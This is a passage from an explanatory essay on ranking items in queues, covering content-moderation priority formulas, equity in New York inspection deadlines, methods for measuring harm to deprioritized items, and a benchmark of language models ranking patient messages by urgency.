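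Suppose commit(t) is the share of the allowed time that has passed. A new report with a 90% chance of escalation scores 0.9 at any α. An old report with a 10% chance of escalation that has used 95% of its time scores 0.1 if α is 0, but 1.05 if α is 1, which ranks it above the new report. In the simulations, raising α reduced the share of reports that missed the deadline, but escalated reports took longer to turn around. A higher α therefore meets more deadlines by delaying the reports most likely to be serious.

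Facebook's formula gives every report the same boost for the same wait. Under the generalized cμ rule, age raises an item's priority only if waiting is making things worse, so item C would stay at zero however long it waited. Facebook's approach makes sense for meeting a deadline, but that is a different goal from minimizing harm. The formula also starts from a probability, so it doesn't distinguish a serious escalation from a minor one.

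A third formula was for checking posts that spread widely. It multiplies a post's predicted views by the largest of 1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂ and w₃p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the post is about civic matters, health and COVID, and the w's are weights. With a weight of 4, a post that is 50% likely to be about health has its predicted views doubled. In the simulations, that weight gave at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, with a modest loss in coverage of widely seen posts overall. The formula doesn't account for whether a post breaks the rules, so it suits monitoring better than enforcement.

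### How Meta ranks posts now

By August 2020, Facebook had moved away from reviewing reports in the order they arrived. Its software ranked them by factors including virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta's public description, last updated in November 2024, lists the same three factors and notes that moderators used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them minor or harmless. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* gives terrorism and suicide as examples of content that goes near the front because it could lead to harm offline. Meta doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how widely a mild violation must spread to overtake a severe one.

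*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ranking rules that platforms use. The first sorts posts by the probability of a violation. The second multiplies that probability by the post's recent views, which is close to the cμ rule. The third multiplies it by the views the post is likely to get from now on. Two of the researchers work at Meta, and Gocmen also worked on QUEST.

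Even the forward-looking rule can waste reviewers' time, because it doesn't account for the option of reviewing a post later. In the paper's example, one text post and one video arrive in every period, and a moderator can review one post per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in total. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video's expected total is 3 + ½ × 24 = 15, so the moderator always reviews the new video and never reviews the text posts, which do 10 units of harm per period.

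A better policy is to let each video run for one period before deciding whether to review it. If last period's video has gone viral, the moderator reviews it. If it hasn't, the moderator reviews the new text post. Every video now does 3 units of harm, but the moderator misses only half of the text posts, which adds another 5. The total is 8 units per period instead of 10, because the moderator spends no time on videos that were about to become harmless.

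The researchers' algorithm turns this into a score by assigning a value to a reviewer's time. In the example, that value is 10 per review, because one more review would prevent the harm from a text post. A post's score is the harm it will do this period plus its expected future harm, with the harm in each possible future capped at 10 because a moderator could step in later with a review valued at 10. This ranks the posts correctly, with a video that has gone viral at 6 + 10 = 16, a text post at 2 + 8 = 10, and a new video at 3 + ½ × 10 = 8.

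For real posts, Gocmen and colleagues propose a simpler version that multiplies the probability of a violation by the sum of recent views and predicted future views, with the same kind of cap on the prediction. In simulations that combined real view histories of YouTube videos with made-up violation probabilities, it cut views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with the existing rules. Alternatively, moderators could have prevented the same number of violating views with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. These gains would be useful if deployment produced similar results. But the objective counts every violating view equally, so a platform would still have to add severity, which Meta lists as a factor.

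In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI to detect and remove posts, and it had begun testing tools built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the change would happen over the next few years. If the AI settles most of the easy cases, a larger share of the human queue will be hard cases, which take longer to review and whose harm is harder to predict.

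### Deciding which posts join the queue

Ordering has limited effect when the queue is too long. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, also consider which posts should enter the queue. In their model, an AI provisionally keeps or removes each post, then decides whether to request human review. Platforms commonly use fixed thresholds for the second decision, sending posts with middling harm scores to reviewers and leaving the rest to the AI.

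Fixed thresholds don't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. Too many posts fall between the thresholds when volume is high, and everything waits. When volume is low, reviewers sit idle while the AI makes mistakes they could have corrected. Thresholds on the average score also miss types of post that look clearly harmful or harmless on average but vary a lot from one post to the next.

Lykouris and Weng's rule admits a post to the review queue only if the loss a review would avoid exceeds the congestion the post would add. The avoidable loss is the expected harm per period from the AI's better guess, multiplied by the number of periods people will keep viewing the post. The rule uses the number of similar posts already waiting as a proxy for congestion, and a weight to put loss and congestion on the same scale.

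Suppose a wrong decision does 1 unit of harm an hour, whether it leaves a harmful post up or takes a harmless one down, and people view each post for ten hours. If a post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the AI's guess causes an average of 0.5 units of harm an hour, or 5 over the ten hours. If the AI is 95% sure, the total falls to 0.5. With a weight of 4, the system admits uncertain posts while fewer than 20 of that type are waiting, and near-certain posts while fewer than 2 of that type are waiting.

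When a reviewer is free, the system chooses the type of post with the most waiting, adjusted for how hard that type is to review. Lykouris and Weng proved that the average loss, compared with an idealized benchmark with the same number of reviewers, grows no faster than the square root of how long posts attract views. If posts stayed in view 100 times as long, the bound would be 10 times as high. With the AI alone, or with a human review for every post, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that time.

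This is an attractive way to protect a queue from overload, but it lets the system decide whether a person reviews a post, not only when. If a post isn't admitted, the AI's decision stands. The same borderline post might get a human review on Tuesday afternoon and none on Saturday night, which would be hard to explain to whoever posted it. The system also learns only from posts that people review, so Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue, with room for one post at a time, for posts whose labels would teach the AI the most.

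### Inspection deadlines in New York

The objectives so far add up harm regardless of who bears it. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) studies what happens when a city also considers differences between neighborhoods. New York's parks department inspects street trees after residents report problems, and the city publishes a deadline for each kind of report. Inspectors had 14 days to respond to a hazard and 8 days to respond to illegal tree damage, but they generally responded to hazards sooner than to illegal damage. They missed many deadlines and never inspected some trees.

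In the mathematical model, each borough has its own inspectors, who divide their time among categories of report and take the oldest first within each category. The chance that a report waits more than z days is at most e^(−sz), where s is the borough's spare capacity for that category, the number of inspections it can do each day beyond those needed to keep up with new reports. The city can promise to inspect 90% of reports within z days if s × z is at least 2.3. That means 2.3 days with one spare inspection a day, or 4.6 days with half a spare inspection a day.

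All the promises draw on the same spare capacity, so shortening one means lengthening another. To minimize total risk-weighted delay, the city should make the length of each promise inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the category's risk and its number of inspected reports. A category that is four times as risky, with the same number of reports, gets a promise half as long. But a borough with a quarter as many reports gets a promise twice as long for equally dangerous trees, because fewer people there are waiting. Residents of that borough could reasonably call this unfair, even though it is efficient.

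Liu and Garg measure inequity by comparing the cost per report in the best-served and worst-served boroughs in each category. The price of equity is the percentage increase in total cost when the city moves from the most efficient plan to one that equalizes these costs. It is zero if the boroughs are alike. The absolute increase depends on how much the boroughs differ and on spare capacity. Under the model's simplest conditions, doubling the spare capacity halves that increase. The percentage doesn't necessarily fall, because the total cost of the efficient plan falls too.

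The department received more reports than it could inspect, so Liu and Garg simulated its work using 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 and the actual number of inspections each day. They counted each uninspected report as a 100-day wait. They then searched for better ways to divide inspectors among boroughs and categories, and tested the resulting plans on data from 2021 and 2022. The table shows each plan's results as a percentage of those from the department's own decisions, so lower is better.

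| Plan | Total cost, 2019 | Borough gap, 2019 | Total cost, 2021 | Borough gap, 2021 | Total cost, 2022 | Borough gap, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 80% | 83% | 76% | 66% | 66% | 62% |
| Most equitable | 90% | 43% | 69% | 46% | 72% | 53% |
| Balanced | 81% | 45% | 74% | 52% | 67% | 50% |

On the 2019 data, the most equitable plan cost 12.8% more than the most efficient one and had a 48.3% smaller gap between boroughs. The balanced plan achieved nearly all of that reduction and cost only about 1% more than the most efficient plan.

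All three plans did better than the department's past practice in every year tested. Their ranking was less stable, and in 2021 the plan tuned for equity had the lowest total cost. So the evidence that the city could improve on its past practice is stronger than the evidence for any particular plan. When Liu and Garg gave the simulated department 25% more inspections, the trade-off between efficiency and equity shrank considerably in absolute terms, as the theory predicts. Letting inspectors work across borough lines improved efficiency by about 5%.

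These results come from simulations and depend on judgments about risk. Inspectors' recorded risk ratings hardly differed between categories, so the researchers set the weights in consultation with the department. The plans also outperformed past practice under most other weights. When all categories had almost equal weights, the plans were about as efficient as past practice but still more equitable.

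### An equity term for building complaints

In *Scaling the Queue*, a later New York study, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) tried to build fairness into the sorting of individual complaints. They trained AI agents on Department of Buildings records of problems such as faulty boilers, broken elevators and lack of heat. The agents learned by trial and error to choose an action for each complaint, such as "inspect now", "escalate" or "defer". Their reward combined speed, cost, keeping people housed, and a penalty for any difference between richer and poorer neighborhoods in the rate of correct escalations.

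Agents trained without the penalty narrowed the gap between neighborhoods but didn't close it. With the penalty, agents trained by one of the two main methods came close to parity but handled about 4% to 7% fewer complaints. Aldridge and colleagues take this as support for Liu and Garg's finding that equity needn't reduce efficiency much.

The study is weaker evidence than that suggests. On elevator complaints, the department's existing rule of thumb outperformed the trained agents. In the heating simulation, the best agent closed about 101 violations in a year, compared with 80 for random choices, a weak baseline. The best boiler agent caught 98.7% of defects but sent 36% of all cases for inspection, and nearly four in five of those were false alarms. The models for sorting housing complaints failed on unseen data from 2020.

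The equity measure also has a problem, because residents of some neighborhoods are less likely to report faults, so a neighborhood with few complaints can still have many faults. Aldridge and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing the number of complaints by one minus the share that are duplicates. This appears to be backwards. If a neighborhood sends 100 complaints and 80 are duplicates, the formula estimates 500 incidents, although the complaints describe only 20. Neighborhoods where people report eagerly would get the largest upward correction. The study also lists applying a correction to the department's own records as future work, so its parity result may not reflect the true number of faults.

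### Whose delay counts

People disagree about what makes a queue fair, and better estimates won't resolve this. Some want the least total harm, and others want a guaranteed maximum wait, equal waits across groups, or arrival order.

The case for minimizing total harm is strongest when delays can kill or ruin people. In the earlier example with 9.5 arrivals an hour, suppose flagged items lose 10 units for every hour they wait and the rest lose 1, and the prioritizer flags the right ones. The average harm per item is 2.1 units with the prioritizer and 5.3 under FIFO. But if each hour an item waits adds the same harm and the queue is overloaded, people with small problems may wait forever. Counting each additional hour as more harmful than the last reduces this problem. It is often more accurate too, since a minor fault can become a serious one. It doesn't help people whose harm the system underestimates,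 such as the sender of an urgent item it failed to flag.

A guaranteed maximum wait, like the cap in the Hamburg simulation, helps those people because it doesn't depend on the score. A deadline also lets people plan, and anyone can check whether an organization met it. But an agency without spare capacity can't meet a deadline for everyone, and a bad target can make things worse. Liu and Garg note that if an agency cares only about its longest delays, its best strategy is to throw away every report past a certain age. Staff can also game deadlines, for instance by closing items early. A guarantee should therefore count discarded items as failures.

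Equal waits across groups make most sense when the differences come from old staffing decisions instead of need. This seems true of New York's tree inspections, since the city could have reduced both total delay and the gap between boroughs. Equality is harder to defend when it can be reached only by making the better-served group wait longer, without helping anyone. This can happen at the extreme in Liu and Garg's model, where perfect equality may require some unnecessary delays. Equal waits in days would also disadvantage a neighborhood with more dangerous trees, which is why Liu and Garg weight each wait by risk. And because boroughs are large, a city could equalize their average waits while some neighborhoods within them still waited far longer than others.

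Many people consider arrival order fair in itself, including some moderators who prefer to take the oldest item first. Everyone can understand the rule, and nobody can move up by writing "urgent" or knowing the right person. It is also the sensible choice when the prioritizer can't tell which items are urgent, because a bad score adds risk without reducing harm. But when the score is good, arrival order makes people in serious trouble wait behind people who could easily have waited.

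Arrival order isn't neutral between groups either. Aldridge and colleagues cite research by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, who found that some New York neighborhoods reported the same kind of problem three times as fast as others, even after accounting for differences between incidents. Reporting was faster in places with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents. If two equally dangerous branches crack on the same morning, under FIFO the inspector goes first to the one that someone reported sooner.

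## Ways to measure harm to deprioritized items

Choosing an objective requires guessing how much harm each hour of waiting will do. Once a prioritizer is running, its owner also needs to find out how much harm its delays have done. This is difficult because the harm falls mostly on items that people look at last or never.

### The quantity to estimate

The harm a prioritizer does to an item is the harm at the wait the item had, minus the harm at the wait it would have had under the comparison order. Over all items, the total is:

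H = Σ [hᵢ(wᵢ) − hᵢ(vᵢ)]

Here wᵢ is item i's actual wait, vᵢ is its wait under the comparison order, and hᵢ(t) is the harm from waiting for time t. If H is negative, the prioritizer prevents more harm than it causes. Summing over only the deprioritized items, where wᵢ is greater than vᵢ, gives the added harm from their longer waits. Both totals matter because H can be negative even when a few delays are very harmful.

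Average waits don't measure total harm when harm rises faster than waiting time. Suppose two tickets each do harm equal to the square of the hours they wait. Under first-in, first-out order, both wait three hours and the total harm is 9 + 9 = 18. If the prioritizer makes one wait one hour and the other five, the average is still three hours, but the total harm is 1 + 25 = 26.

The choice of comparison order can determine whether the prioritizer appears to have increased or reduced harm. Compared with FIFO, the ticket that waited five hours had 25 − 9 = 16 units of extra harm. If a human triager would have reached it in an hour, the extra harm is 24 units. If staff would otherwise have taken the newest tickets first and left it for six hours, the prioritizer reduced the harm by 11 units.

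An organization's records normally include wᵢ. For FIFO, it can estimate vᵢ by replaying the log with the real arrival and review times but taking items in order of arrival. Human triage is harder to replay, because someone has to say what order they would have chosen without seeing the prioritizer's. Harm is even harder to measure, because the urgent items in a live queue aren't identified in advance, as they are in benchmarks that penalize a model for ranking them too low.

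### Items that nobody examines

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes how human decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant would skip court only by releasing them. In a queue, the prioritizer helps determine which outcomes are recorded. If it ranks an urgent item low and reviewers run out of time before reaching it, nobody records that the item was urgent. The organization then can't find the miss when it checks the prioritizer against its records.

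Suppose a prioritizer flags 450 of 500 urgent items and staff read only flagged items. The records will contain 450 urgent items, all of them flagged, so the prioritizer will seem to catch 100% of urgent items when it catches 90%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. Lenient judges release more people, so more of their defendants have known outcomes. Researchers can have a model choose which of those released defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compare the results. In a queue, the equivalent of a lenient judge is a reviewer who reads further down the list than colleagues do, but the method can't measure outcomes for items that no reviewer reaches.

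Another common correction is to give more weight to rarely examined items. If reviewers open one in ten items of some kind, each opened item can stand for ten. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that this requires every item to have some chance of being examined, which is rarely true when experts agree that certain cases need no further look. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only by assuming that every item has such a chance and that nothing outside the recorded data influenced both the choice to examine an item and its outcome. When decision-makers know things that aren't in the data, it can give only a range.

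Selective labels can also make a model rank unexamined items backwards. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that read ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart problem that doesn't show on an ECG. When the ECG looks alarming, doctors test almost everyone, and 10% of those they test have the hidden problem. When the ECG looks normal, doctors test 90% of the patients with the hidden problem, because of their symptoms, and 10% of those without it. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs then have the hidden problem, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. A model trained on tested patients therefore learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk.

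Something similar happened with real data. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone an invasive heart test, to predict which of them would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among such patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who doesn't, so chance is 0.5. Among untested patients, the models did worse than chance, scoring 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major heart problems within 30 days. The different outcome could explain some of the drop, but it was predictable in these patients, because models trained only on types of heart attack that show on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709.

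Even when everyone's outcome is on record, overall accuracy can hide harm to people nobody has examined yet. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated adding laboratory results to a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They compared it with a model retrained on the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of visits it rated riskiest. Adding the results raised the share of admitted patients who were flagged from 35.9% to 38.4%, but cut it from 18.8% to 4.2% among those without laboratory results. This drop occurred mainly because the model had learned, correctly, that untested patients are less sick on average.

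The pattern was almost the same at a second hospital. Guaranteeing the untested patients their former share of the list brought their figure back to 18.7% and left the overall figure at 38.1%. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would have had no reason to make this change.

### Rankings that confirm themselves

Self-confirming labels provide misleading evidence because people act on whatever they see first, and the system counts those actions as proof that the items were important. This differs from selective labels, where the evidence is missing.

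Suppose a reader notices 90% of messages at the top of the inbox and 5% of those in forty-fifth place, and answers half of the messages they notice in either place. They will reply to 45% of the top messages and 2.5% of the lower ones, an eighteenfold difference that comes entirely from position. Search engine researchers call this position bias. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims et al., 2016) corrects for it by weighting each click by the inverse of the chance that the user looked at that position. In the example, 45% divided by 0.9 and 2.5% divided by 0.05 both give 50%. The correction is accurate only if the estimates of how often users look at each position are accurate, and it can't help with positions nobody looks at.

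Retraining feeds the bias back into later models. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) explains that a deployed model skews the data used to train the next one, and past rankings come to look more accurate than they were.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how far such a loop can go. In its model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen by drawing a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, one color for each area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that area's color goes into the urn. When a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second. When the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting balls and early luck, so it can be uneven even though the areas are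 the same.

Residents report crimes whether or not the officer is nearby, so their reports weaken the feedback loop. In the 10% and 11% example, the first area should get 48% of visits. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46% if residents' reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, but only 29% if reports have 5% of the weight. The equivalent in an inbox is a follow-up message or a phone call from someone who got no reply. A prioritizer that learns from these as well as from the reader's clicks is partly protected from the loop, but it still gets no signal from senders who give up quietly.

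### Promoting low-ranked items at random

The most direct way to find missed urgent items is to move a random sample of low-ranked items to the front and see what they contain. Because the sample is random, it represents all the low-ranked items.

Misses are hard to measure because they are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items are urgent, and the prioritizer flags 1,000 items, including 450 of the urgent ones. The other 50 urgent items are among the 9,000 unflagged ones, or one in 180. Promoting 300 unflagged items finds about 1.7 urgent ones on average. Nearly one time in five, it finds none, and a manager might conclude that the prioritizer is safe. But finding none in 300 is consistent with as many as about 90 missed urgent items.

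Promoting a sample of 1,800 unflagged items, a fifth of the total, finds about 10 urgent ones, so the best estimate for all unflagged items is 10 × 5 = 50. A standard 95% interval for a count of 10 runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, which puts the true number between roughly 24 and 92. The prioritizer could therefore be missing anywhere from 5% to 17% of urgent items. That range is wide given that the 1,800 reviews take 180 hours at six minutes each.

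If reviewers would have reached every item anyway, the audit adds no reviews, but it makes other items wait longer. In the earlier queue, with one reviewer, six-minute reviews and 95% load, flagging 10% of items gives flagged items an average wait of 6.3 minutes and unflagged ones 126. Promoting 300 of the 9,000 unflagged items adds 4 minutes to the average wait of the rest. Promoting 1,800 adds 29 minutes, including for the 40 or so urgent items that the audit doesn't pick, while flagged items wait only about a minute and a half longer.

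Random promotion can in principle also show how much harm the delay does, because the promoted items and those left behind differ only in how long they wait. But comparing 10 urgent items with 40 will detect only very large effects. An organization that only wants to count misses can have extra staff read the sample separately, without changing the queue order, though it should still act on any urgent items they find.

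Lykouris and Weng note that reserving a fixed block of reviewers' time for this work can be wasteful when traffic fluctuates. Their one-post queue for training the AI takes little of reviewers' time, but it doesn't measure the miss rate by itself, because the posts in it aren't a random sample.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

Most of the urgent items missed by a prioritizer with any skill will score just below the cut-off for flagging. Suppose 42 of the 50 missed items are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged items, and 8 are among the other 8,000. Reviewing 800 items from the first group and 1,000 from the second would find about 35 missed urgent items, compared with 10 if the same 1,800 reviews were spread evenly across all unflagged items.

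To estimate the total, each miss found in the first group counts as 1.25 items and each miss found in the second counts as 8. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, drops from about 14 to about 8. This gain depends on the scores placing misses disproportionately near the cut-off. If the misses were spread evenly, sampling more heavily there would make the estimate worse.

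This approach is worst at finding the mistakes the prioritizer makes with the most confidence. About one time in three, the audit above would find none of the 8 low-scoring misses, and an audit that sampled only near the cut-off would never find any. Those misses could well be the worst errors, such as a new kind of emergency or a message from someone like the plumber, whose email was unlike anything the reader usually opens. So every item needs some chance of selection, and the organization needs to record that chance to weight the results. Audits to catch people gaming the order may need to sample elsewhere, including among the highest-ranked items.

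### Randomizing near-ties

Another option is to randomize only the close cases. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) analyzes this "tie-breaker" design. In a queue, the top items always go to the front, the bottom items never do, and a coin toss decides for items in a band around the cut-off. Comparing the two groups within that band shows how being moved to the front affects borderline items.

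Without randomizing, analysts can still compare items just above the cut-off with items just below it (regression discontinuity). Kluger and Owen (2021) show in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* that this needs about 2.8 times as many subjects to estimate the effect at a single score equally well. Randomizing in the band does little harm, because items with nearly equal scores have nearly equal claims to go first, but it doesn't measure the effect on items far below the band.

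The coin toss has to change the wait enough for any harm to be measurable. Swapping two neighbors in a queue of six-minute reviews changes each wait by six minutes, which does no measurable harm to most items. Moving a borderline item between the flagged and unflagged classes changes its wait by about two hours in the queue above.

*Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole queue. Its example is a county housing program with several priority tiers, each served first-come, first-served. People at higher risk of homelessness have a better chance of being assigned to the top tier, but assignment stays partly random, and the designer sets a minimum for how well the program must serve those in most need. In simulations based on 2,317 people's records, the best designs kept most of the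 targeting and estimated treatment effects only modestly less precisely than a pure lottery.

Randomly assigning people to tiers then shows how housing affects those who would get it from one tier but not from another. Lee and colleagues assume that outcomes depend on whether people get housing and not on how soon. They leave the effects of timing to future work, so their method doesn't yet measure the harm from delay, and delay is all that a pure prioritizer controls.

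### Why testing on half the items misleads

Software companies usually test a change by applying it to a random half of users. In a queue, this test is unreliable because the two halves compete for the same reviewers.

In the earlier queue, 9.5 items arrive an hour, the prioritizer flags 20% of them, and everything would wait 114 minutes under FIFO. Suppose the company lets flagged items jump ahead only if they are in the test half. These items wait about 6 minutes and everything else waits 126, so the average wait is 102 minutes in the test half and 126 in the control half. The prioritizer saves no time on average across both halves, but it seems to save 24 minutes per item because the test half's 12-minute gain came from making the control half wait 12 minutes longer.

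The test also doesn't detect the harm to unflagged items, because they wait 126 minutes in both halves. If the company applied the prioritizer to every item, unflagged items would wait 141 minutes, 27 more than under FIFO.

A simple comparison can also underestimate the difference between two rules. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (Jia, Johari and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for assigning computing tasks to servers, where tasks under the worse rule benefit from the shorter queues that the better rule creates. One correction credits each task with what happens to the tasks that follow it. This removes most of the bias, but in their simulations the corrected estimates generally varied 50 to 500 times as much as the simple estimates. Jia and colleagues reduce the variation by combining estimates based on response times with estimates based on queue lengths.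 The two should agree on average because of Little's law, under which the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there.

### Switching the prioritizer on and off

A switchback experiment avoids most of this problem by applying one ordering to the whole queue at a time. The prioritizer is on in some randomly chosen periods and off in others. Comparing the two sets of periods captures the effect on everyone, including those who wait longer because others went ahead.

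*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used this design at five groups of English hospitals, switching the AI's prioritization on or off by day. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of chest X-rays from general practice*, the protocol for an earlier trial, randomized half-days.

The main weakness is carryover, since a backlog from one period affects the next. In Woznitza and colleagues' trial, the median wait for an X-ray report was more than a day in both groups, so X-rays from an "off" day could still be in the queue on an "on" day, when newly flagged ones would go ahead of them. That would exaggerate the difference in reporting times, for the same reason as in the half-and-half test.

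Longer periods reduce carryover but leave fewer periods to compare, so busy and quiet days are less likely to balance out. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central design choice. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), Bojinov and colleagues suggest running a series of experiments to learn how long carryover lasts.

Analysts can also discard the data just after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that without this step, halving the error can require an experiment eight times as long. With a well-chosen discard period, it requires one a little more than four times as long. The discard period has to be long enough for the queue to settle, which can take days near full capacity.

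These trials also need many items. Woznitza and colleagues calculated that detecting a ten-day cut in the time to a lung cancer diagnosis would take 265 cancers in each group. Since about 0.6% of the X-rays would lead to a diagnosis, they planned for 100,000. Even so, of the 558 patients diagnosed with cancer, only 55 had X-rays that the AI had called normal. Prioritization was most likely to delay these patients. The published breakdown of their waits combines "on" and "off" days, so it doesn't show whether prioritization made them wait longer, and comparing such small groups would be imprecise anyway.

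### Learning from busy periods and from people who give up

One way to estimate the harm from waiting without changing the order of items is to compare similar items that arrive at busy and quiet times. An item that arrives just after a rush waits longer than one that arrives in a quiet hour. If chance alone determines which items arrive when, comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the extra wait. Low-ranked items are especially useful for this because their waits vary most with how busy the system is.

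But busy periods often differ from quiet ones in other ways. Lee and colleagues give the example of a housing program that gets more applications when the economy is bad and applicants' prospects are worse anyway. Reviewers may also hurry when the queue is long, so a bad outcome could come from a careless review instead of a late one. Such a comparison estimates the harm per hour of waiting, which still has to be combined with the number of hours the prioritizer added.

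Some people leave a queue before anyone gets to them. Patients walk out of emergency departments, and customers with unanswered tickets go elsewhere. Excluding them from the average wait makes the queue look better than it was, and each departure also shortens the wait for those behind.

*Self-reporting and screening* (Yefenof, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) shows how to account for people who leave before being seen. It uses time-to-event analysis, a set of methods for data in which some times are only partly known, to estimate patience, the time someone will wait before leaving. Suppose a nurse calls three patients after three hours. One is still there, so their patience is longer than three hours. Another told the desk when they left after two hours, so their patience was exactly two hours. The third left without telling anyone, so their patience was between zero and three hours. Combining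 many such records gives the share of people who would leave by any given time, and therefore how many more would leave if a different order made them wait longer.

Yefenof and colleagues applied this method to more than 85,000 records from a US emergency department in 2008. They assumed that among patients of similar severity, patience is unrelated to how long the patient would have had to wait. A prioritizer can break this assumption. If it ranks people with milder symptoms lower, and those people are also quicker to go home, long waits and short patience will occur together. The method also doesn't measure what happened to people after they left, so measuring the harm requires following them up.

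### The ethics of random delay

Any design that randomizes the order makes some people wait longer by chance. Someone always has to wait in a busy queue, but delaying a person is worse when there is good reason to think they need help first, so random promotion and tie-breaking are easier to justify than randomly moving flagged items down. Tie-breaking affects people with similar claims to priority. Promotion spreads the delay over many items, most of which aren't urgent, although a large audit can still delay each one by half an hour, as in the earlier example.

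Switching a prioritizer off for a day delays flagged patients who might have benefited from priority. This is defensible while nobody knows whether the tool helps. Before Woznitza and colleagues' trial reported its results, NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments and technology, had found too little evidence to recommend AI for reading chest X-rays. The trial also limited the risk, because radiographers could flag a worrying X-ray on any day and whoever wrote the report could see the AI's findings in both groups.

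The researchers didn't ask patients for consent. They argued that asking would have been impractical and could have changed how carefully staff looked at the images. An ethics committee approved the trial, and hospitals displayed notices explaining how to opt out. Only one person did, which could mean that patients had no objection or that few read the notices.

Notices are harder to arrange where there is no waiting room. Someone who emails a company or reports an abusive post may never learn that they were delayed at random. The organization running the experiment should therefore exclude obvious emergencies, cap the extra wait, and decide in advance what results would make it stop. It should also consider the harm of not experimenting, since people whom an unaudited system wrongly ranks low will keep waiting without anyone finding out.

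## Benchmark tests of how well models rank urgency

When a prioritizer misses urgent items in a live queue, people may never discover them. A benchmark avoids this problem by using a fixed set of items already labeled for urgency. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) introduces PMR-Bench, which tests how well language models order patients' messages to doctors by urgency. In most related tests, a model only labels one case at a time.

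### The messages and their labels

PMR-Bench contains 1,569 messages. Of these, 1,121 come from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions, and 388 are real messages to a large US medical center. The research team wrote the other 60 and attached real patients' records, without identifying details, so that it could publish them.

Each message has one of six urgency levels:

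- **Level 1:** the patient needs emergency care.
- **Level 2:** the patient needs care the same day.
- **Level 3:** the patient needs a visit within one to three days.
- **Level 4:** the patient needs a visit, but not at any particular time.
- **Level 5:** the patient needs advice on treating the problem at home.
- **Level 6:** the patient needs nothing further.

For the Reddit and hospital messages, a language model inferred the urgency level from the clinician's reply. A message got level 1 if the clinician told the patient to go to the emergency department, and level 5 if the clinician suggested a decongestant. For the 60 written messages, nurses and doctors compared pairs and said which patient should come first. Two of them judged the same 20 pairs and agreed on 17, so even an expert wouldn't match the labels every time.

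The researchers call a pair easy if its messages are at least four levels apart, medium if they are two or three levels apart, and hard if they are closer than that.

### Comparing every pair

Gatto and colleagues give the model two messages, A and B, presenting one as from an "existing patient" and the other as from a "new patient", and ask whether the new patient's message is more urgent. The model's yes-or-no answer can depend on which message is presented as the new one. For example, it might give "yes" a 60% probability when B is the new message and 70% when A is, which would imply that each message is more urgent than the other. The researchers therefore ask the question both ways and pick the message with the higher probability of "yes", which is A in this example.

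To sort an inbox, the system compares every pair of messages and ranks them by their wins, with a bonus for winning by a wide margin. Thirty messages make 435 pairs, which take 870 questions at two per pair. A standard sorting algorithm would need fewer comparisons, but when the model makes mistakes, the algorithm's result can depend on the order the messages started in. The extra work is acceptable because the system can sort while the doctor is away. It can also reuse old comparisons, so a new message added to an inbox of 30 requires only 60 more questions.

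Counting wins averages out the model's random mistakes but doesn't correct consistent ones. For example, a patient's message that makes an emergency sound minor could lose nearly every comparison.

### NDCG and T-NDCG

The usual score for a ranking is NDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, which comes from research on search engines. Each item has a relevance value, which is higher for more urgent messages. NDCG divides each item's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the best possible order. An item's relevance counts in full in first place, at 63% in second and at 39% in fifth.

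Suppose an inbox has five messages, one at each level from 1 to 5, with relevance values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best order has a total of:

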